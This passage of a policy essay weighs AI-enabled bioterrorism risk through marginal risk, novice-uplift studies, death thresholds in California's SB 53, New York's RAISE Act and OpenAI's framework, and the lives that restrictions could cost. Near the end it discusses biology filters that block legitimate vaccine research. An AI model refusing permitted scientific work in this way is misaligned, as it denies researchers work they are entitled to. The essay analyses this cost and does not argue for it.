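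Some readers were more alarmed than Anthropic. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) stressed that the company had acted voluntarily and that no law would have required it to.

### A low toll and a changing capability

The *New York Times* writer Carl Zimmer observed that, as far as the public knows, biological weapons have killed very few people since the Second World War. People who warn about AI-enabled bioterrorism accept this. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says most people do not want to commit terrorism because "They're busy." The few who do want to rarely have the expertise. The article then describes the fear that AI will give them the skill they lack. In an essay earlier in 2026, Amodei wrote that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

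This is Kaufman's argument about lone attackers, with AI as the main reason the barriers fall. The low death toll from past bioterrorism doesn't refute it, because that toll would be the same whether or not the skills were about to spread. But the argument still needs evidence that the share of people with the skills is rising, and the toll doesn't provide it.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what would exist without it:

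marginal risk = expected deaths with the technology − expected deaths without it

Bioterrorism was a danger before AI, so a regulator judging an AI system should use the difference between the risk with AI and the risk without it. Righetti estimates that if AI passes both of his tests, this difference is 12,000 deaths a year worldwide, which he values at about $100 billion. He subtracted one median from another to get that figure, so the difference in expected deaths would be larger.

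Sceptics usually argue that people could find the same information with a search engine. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* concedes that attackers in Oregon and the sender of the anthrax letters managed without AI. It proposes measuring capability by the resources a task takes, including time, rather than by whether someone can do it at all. If AI cuts a project from three years to one, more people will finish it, even if AI makes nothing newly possible. On this view, the sceptics are right about search engines but overlook this more important effect.

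The answer also depends on what a regulator compares the new system with. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 20 percent over the one before, each increase looks modest, but the final risk is about six times the original (1.2¹⁰). OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, avoids this problem by comparing the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021.

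The same difficulty arises between companies. Anthropic describes users who turned to a competitor's less restrictive model when Claude refused their requests. In those cases, Claude's refusal may have reduced the risk very little, and a competitor could say the same about its own model's refusals. The risk each company adds can be small even when the risk from the whole industry is large. This is a better argument for rules that apply to every company than for leaving any one of them alone.

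### What novices can do with AI

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that AI helps beginners a great deal on paper and much less, so far, in the laboratory.

In 2025 Anthropic asked people without specialist training to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without.

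The Active Site trial of 153 novices found no such effect in the laboratory. Four people with AI and five without it completed the main tasks. A trial of that size would miss a doubling of the success rate, from 6 to 12 percent, about three times in four. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

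That evidence is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but people now use stronger ones. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. It added stronger restrictions as a precaution, without having shown that its models had become dangerous.

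### Why a test score is not a death toll

Testing an AI mainly helps estimate one of Righetti's six factors, the share of people who are able to make a virus. A high score is therefore of little use for estimating deaths until someone combines it with the other five factors.

The pooled result from Active Site can be converted into a death toll by assuming that AI makes every group 1.4 times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else. Righetti's yearly chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15 to 0.21 percent, and his median toll from 2,000 to 2,800 deaths worldwide. The extra 800 would include about 32 Americans, fewer than die on the roads in eight hours. The yearly chance would rise to 0.39 percent at the top of the trial's range and fall to 0.11 percent at the bottom.

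The calculation probably understates the effect, because people who found the work easier might be more willing to try it. It is still much closer to what a regulator needs than a headline about AI beating virologists. It also shows why a survey may be of little use without estimates of how much the risk has risen. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70 percent of more than 100 national security experts think AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Experts could have agreed with that whether they thought the risk had risen by a fifth or a hundredfold.

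### Thresholds counted in deaths

Lawmakers and companies also need to decide which AI dangers are big enough for special rules, and several have set the threshold as a number of deaths. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which defines "critical harm", in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. OpenAI's framework uses the term "severe harm".

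About 100 people a day died on American roads in 2025, which gives a sense of scale.

| Rule | Deaths or serious injuries | Alternative measure | Time for American roads to kill that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 in a single incident | More than $1 billion of property damage | Half a day |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion of damage | One day |
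| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Three weeks or more |

The last column understates the harm from road traffic, because all three rules also count serious injuries. At the two million disabling injuries a year that Mueller and Stewart cite, American traffic passes California's threshold about every 13 minutes.

California's threshold determines which dangers a company must plan for. It does not rank them against car accidents, though someone could use the table to argue that lawmakers are overreacting to as many deaths as traffic causes in half a day. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on what it costs and what it prevents. If, hypothetically, ten developers each spent $5 million a year to comply, then at $14.2 million per life the law would need to save about 3.5 lives a year, which it could do by preventing one incident with 51 deaths every 14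 years. Planning and publishing are cheap compared with the airport screening and wars in Mueller and Stewart's totals.

A single-incident threshold covers harm that happens too quickly for anyone to correct. If a faulty car kills a few people a month, investigators can find the fault and the manufacturer can recall the car. An epidemic could kill thousands before anyone knew where it had started. The threshold also covers harm too large for a company to pay for, which Lipsitch and his co-authors gave as a reason companies neglect rare disasters.

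California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out deaths that happen one at a time, however many there are. If an AI system gave bad medical advice that contributed to 10,000 separate deaths, the definition would not cover them, though it would cover a single incident that killed 51 people. It also leaves out the suicides of people who had confided in ChatGPT, over which families have sued OpenAI. If each death counts equally, the definition is hard to defend as a ranking of harms, but it can be a sensible division of labour if other laws cover the scattered deaths.

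The threshold also puts 51 deaths and 51 million in the same category. If the distribution of deaths is heavy-tailed, most of the expected harm comes from disasters far above the threshold, so a company could satisfy the definition by planning only for those that barely qualify. None of the attacks on Leitenberg's list killed 50 people, so companies have no past biological attack to plan from, even at the bottom of the range.

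California's definition covers probability only in the words "foreseeable and material". Companies could interpret those words very differently, and one might ignore a danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year while another spends millions on it. The definition treats marginal risk more carefully. It requires the model to contribute materially to the harm, and it excludes information that people can already get in similar form from sources other than AI models of this kind. A company therefore cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers.

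If the death and money thresholds were meant to match, they imply a value for each life. At $14.2 million each, 50 lives are worth $710 million, close to California's $1 billion. OpenAI's figures match less closely. If "thousands" means 3,000 deaths and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the money equals the value of about 14,000 lives. Under OpenAI's figures, a disaster that kills people therefore counts as severe at a much lower dollar value than one that only destroys property.

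Anthropic took another approach, proposing rules that would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks and use revenue and spending to identify very large developers. An official can check a company's spending before anything goes wrong, but would have to imagine a future event to estimate how many people it would kill. Spending is a poor guide to danger, though, if a cheaper model can do the same harm.

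### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Rasmussen's claim that the warnings are "an attempt at evading regulation" is hard to reconcile with what the companies asked for. Amodei wants governments to require companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic's proposal would make developers answer to an agency with power to act. Gates said that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough."

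A narrower version of the charge is more plausible. Anthropic's proposal for the most capable models concentrates on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Laws built around those four could leave out fraud, surveillance and bad advice, which do harm every day. A company might happily accept strict rules for an event it thinks will never happen if they replaced rules that would affect its products now.

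The best experimental evidence suggests that warnings about AI catastrophe do not distract the public from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

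Reading a few headlines is different from setting a legislature's agenda, where time is short and one bill can push out another. California still passed laws on both catastrophic and everyday harms. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Competition is clearer in budgets, because a dollar can be spent only once. In Leitenberg's figures for the CDC, money for bioterrorism rose sharply while money for chronic disease stayed almost flat, which is consistent with crowding out but does not prove it. The danger of distraction is therefore greater when governments fund large biodefence programmes than when they require companies to publish safety plans.

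Premature warnings can also weaken later ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* collects early headlines, including one that ChatGPT "could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy". Models released well after those headlines made no measurable difference to the novices in the Active Site trial. People who remember the early warnings have some reason to discount new ones, even though the models have changed.

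### Do everyday comparisons excuse inaction?

The opposite danger is that a comparison with accidents makes a growing threat look negligible. On March 9, 2020, President Trump compared the 37,000 Americans who had died of flu the previous year with the 22 who had died of Covid-19 so far. The figures were roughly accurate that day, but Covid-19 went on to kill more than 1.2 million Americans. Deaths to date are a very poor guide to how many people a contagious disease will kill when it is in its first weeks. Similarly, the number of past biological attacks is a poor guide to future risk if more people are gaining the means to carry one out.

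This does not show that the comparison caused inaction, since officials had many other reasons to delay. Accident comparisons also did little to change counterterrorism spending. They may matter more when people already want a reason to do nothing, as companies facing expensive rules might.

According to IT之家, the law professor Mateusz Blaszczyk warned that people sceptical about the risk of human extinction should still take seriously the ways autonomous AI could worsen cyberattacks and surveillance. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND, a research institute, called AI-enabled bioweapons potentially catastrophic but manageable and listed nine ways to reduce the danger.

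### Lives that restrictions could cost

Restricting AI can also lead to deaths, which should be weighed against the deaths that restrictions might prevent. They are easy to overlook because nobody can identify a patient who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier. Amodei illustrates the harm of delay with the example of his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

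Driving offers the best data. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the self-driving car company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the distance is too short to measure deaths alone, because American drivers kill about one person per 90 million miles. If cars like these drove a tenth of American miles with 80 percent fewer deaths, they would save about 2,900 lives a year, and each year of delay would mean roughly that many more deaths.

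Rules against biological misuse would not delay self-driving cars. SB 53 applies to developers of very large general-purpose models, and filters on questions about viruses don't affect the software that drives a car. The number of lives lost to delay depends on how broad a restriction is, and a general slowdown, which Amodei wants, could delay far more.

Medicine is where that would matter most, and here the numbers have to be hypothetical. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a slowdown postpones this by one year. The cost is 60,000 American lives, more than a year's road deaths. The break-even method gives the reduction in risk that would make up for it:

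- An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people worldwide, including 100,000 Americans: 60,000 / 100,000 = 60 percentage points
- An epidemic that kills a billion people, including 40 million Americans: 60,000 / 40 million = 0.15 percentage points

No forecaster puts the chance of the smaller epidemic anywhere near 60 percent, so on these figures preventing it could not justify a slowdown. Preventing the larger one could, if a slowdown cut its chance by at least 0.15 percentage points. The case for a general slowdown therefore depends on a worst case like Gates's, or on the other dangers that Amodei gives as his main reasons. Ordinary forecasts of bioterrorism support only measures with smaller downsides.

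A slowdown may also lead to fewer than 60,000 deaths. Amodei wants companies to pace development, not stop it, and new treatments depend on clinical trials as well as AI. But the number could also be higher, because cancer is only one disease and AI might prevent more than a tenth of cancer deaths.

A filter aimed at biology does less harm than a slowdown but hinders the researchers most likely to save lives. The grant application on relatives of smallpox concerned weakening a virus, which is a step towards vaccines but also shows what makes such viruses dangerous. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably distinguish the two purposes, and wants to give verified scientists fuller access. If filters delayed the hypothetical gain against cancer by one week instead of one year, the number of lives lost to the delay would fall to about 1,150. The filters would then be justified if they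 cut the probability of the smaller epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, or that of the larger one by 0.003 points. The real delay is hard to measure because a scientist who is refused may switch to another model, do the work by hand or drop the project.
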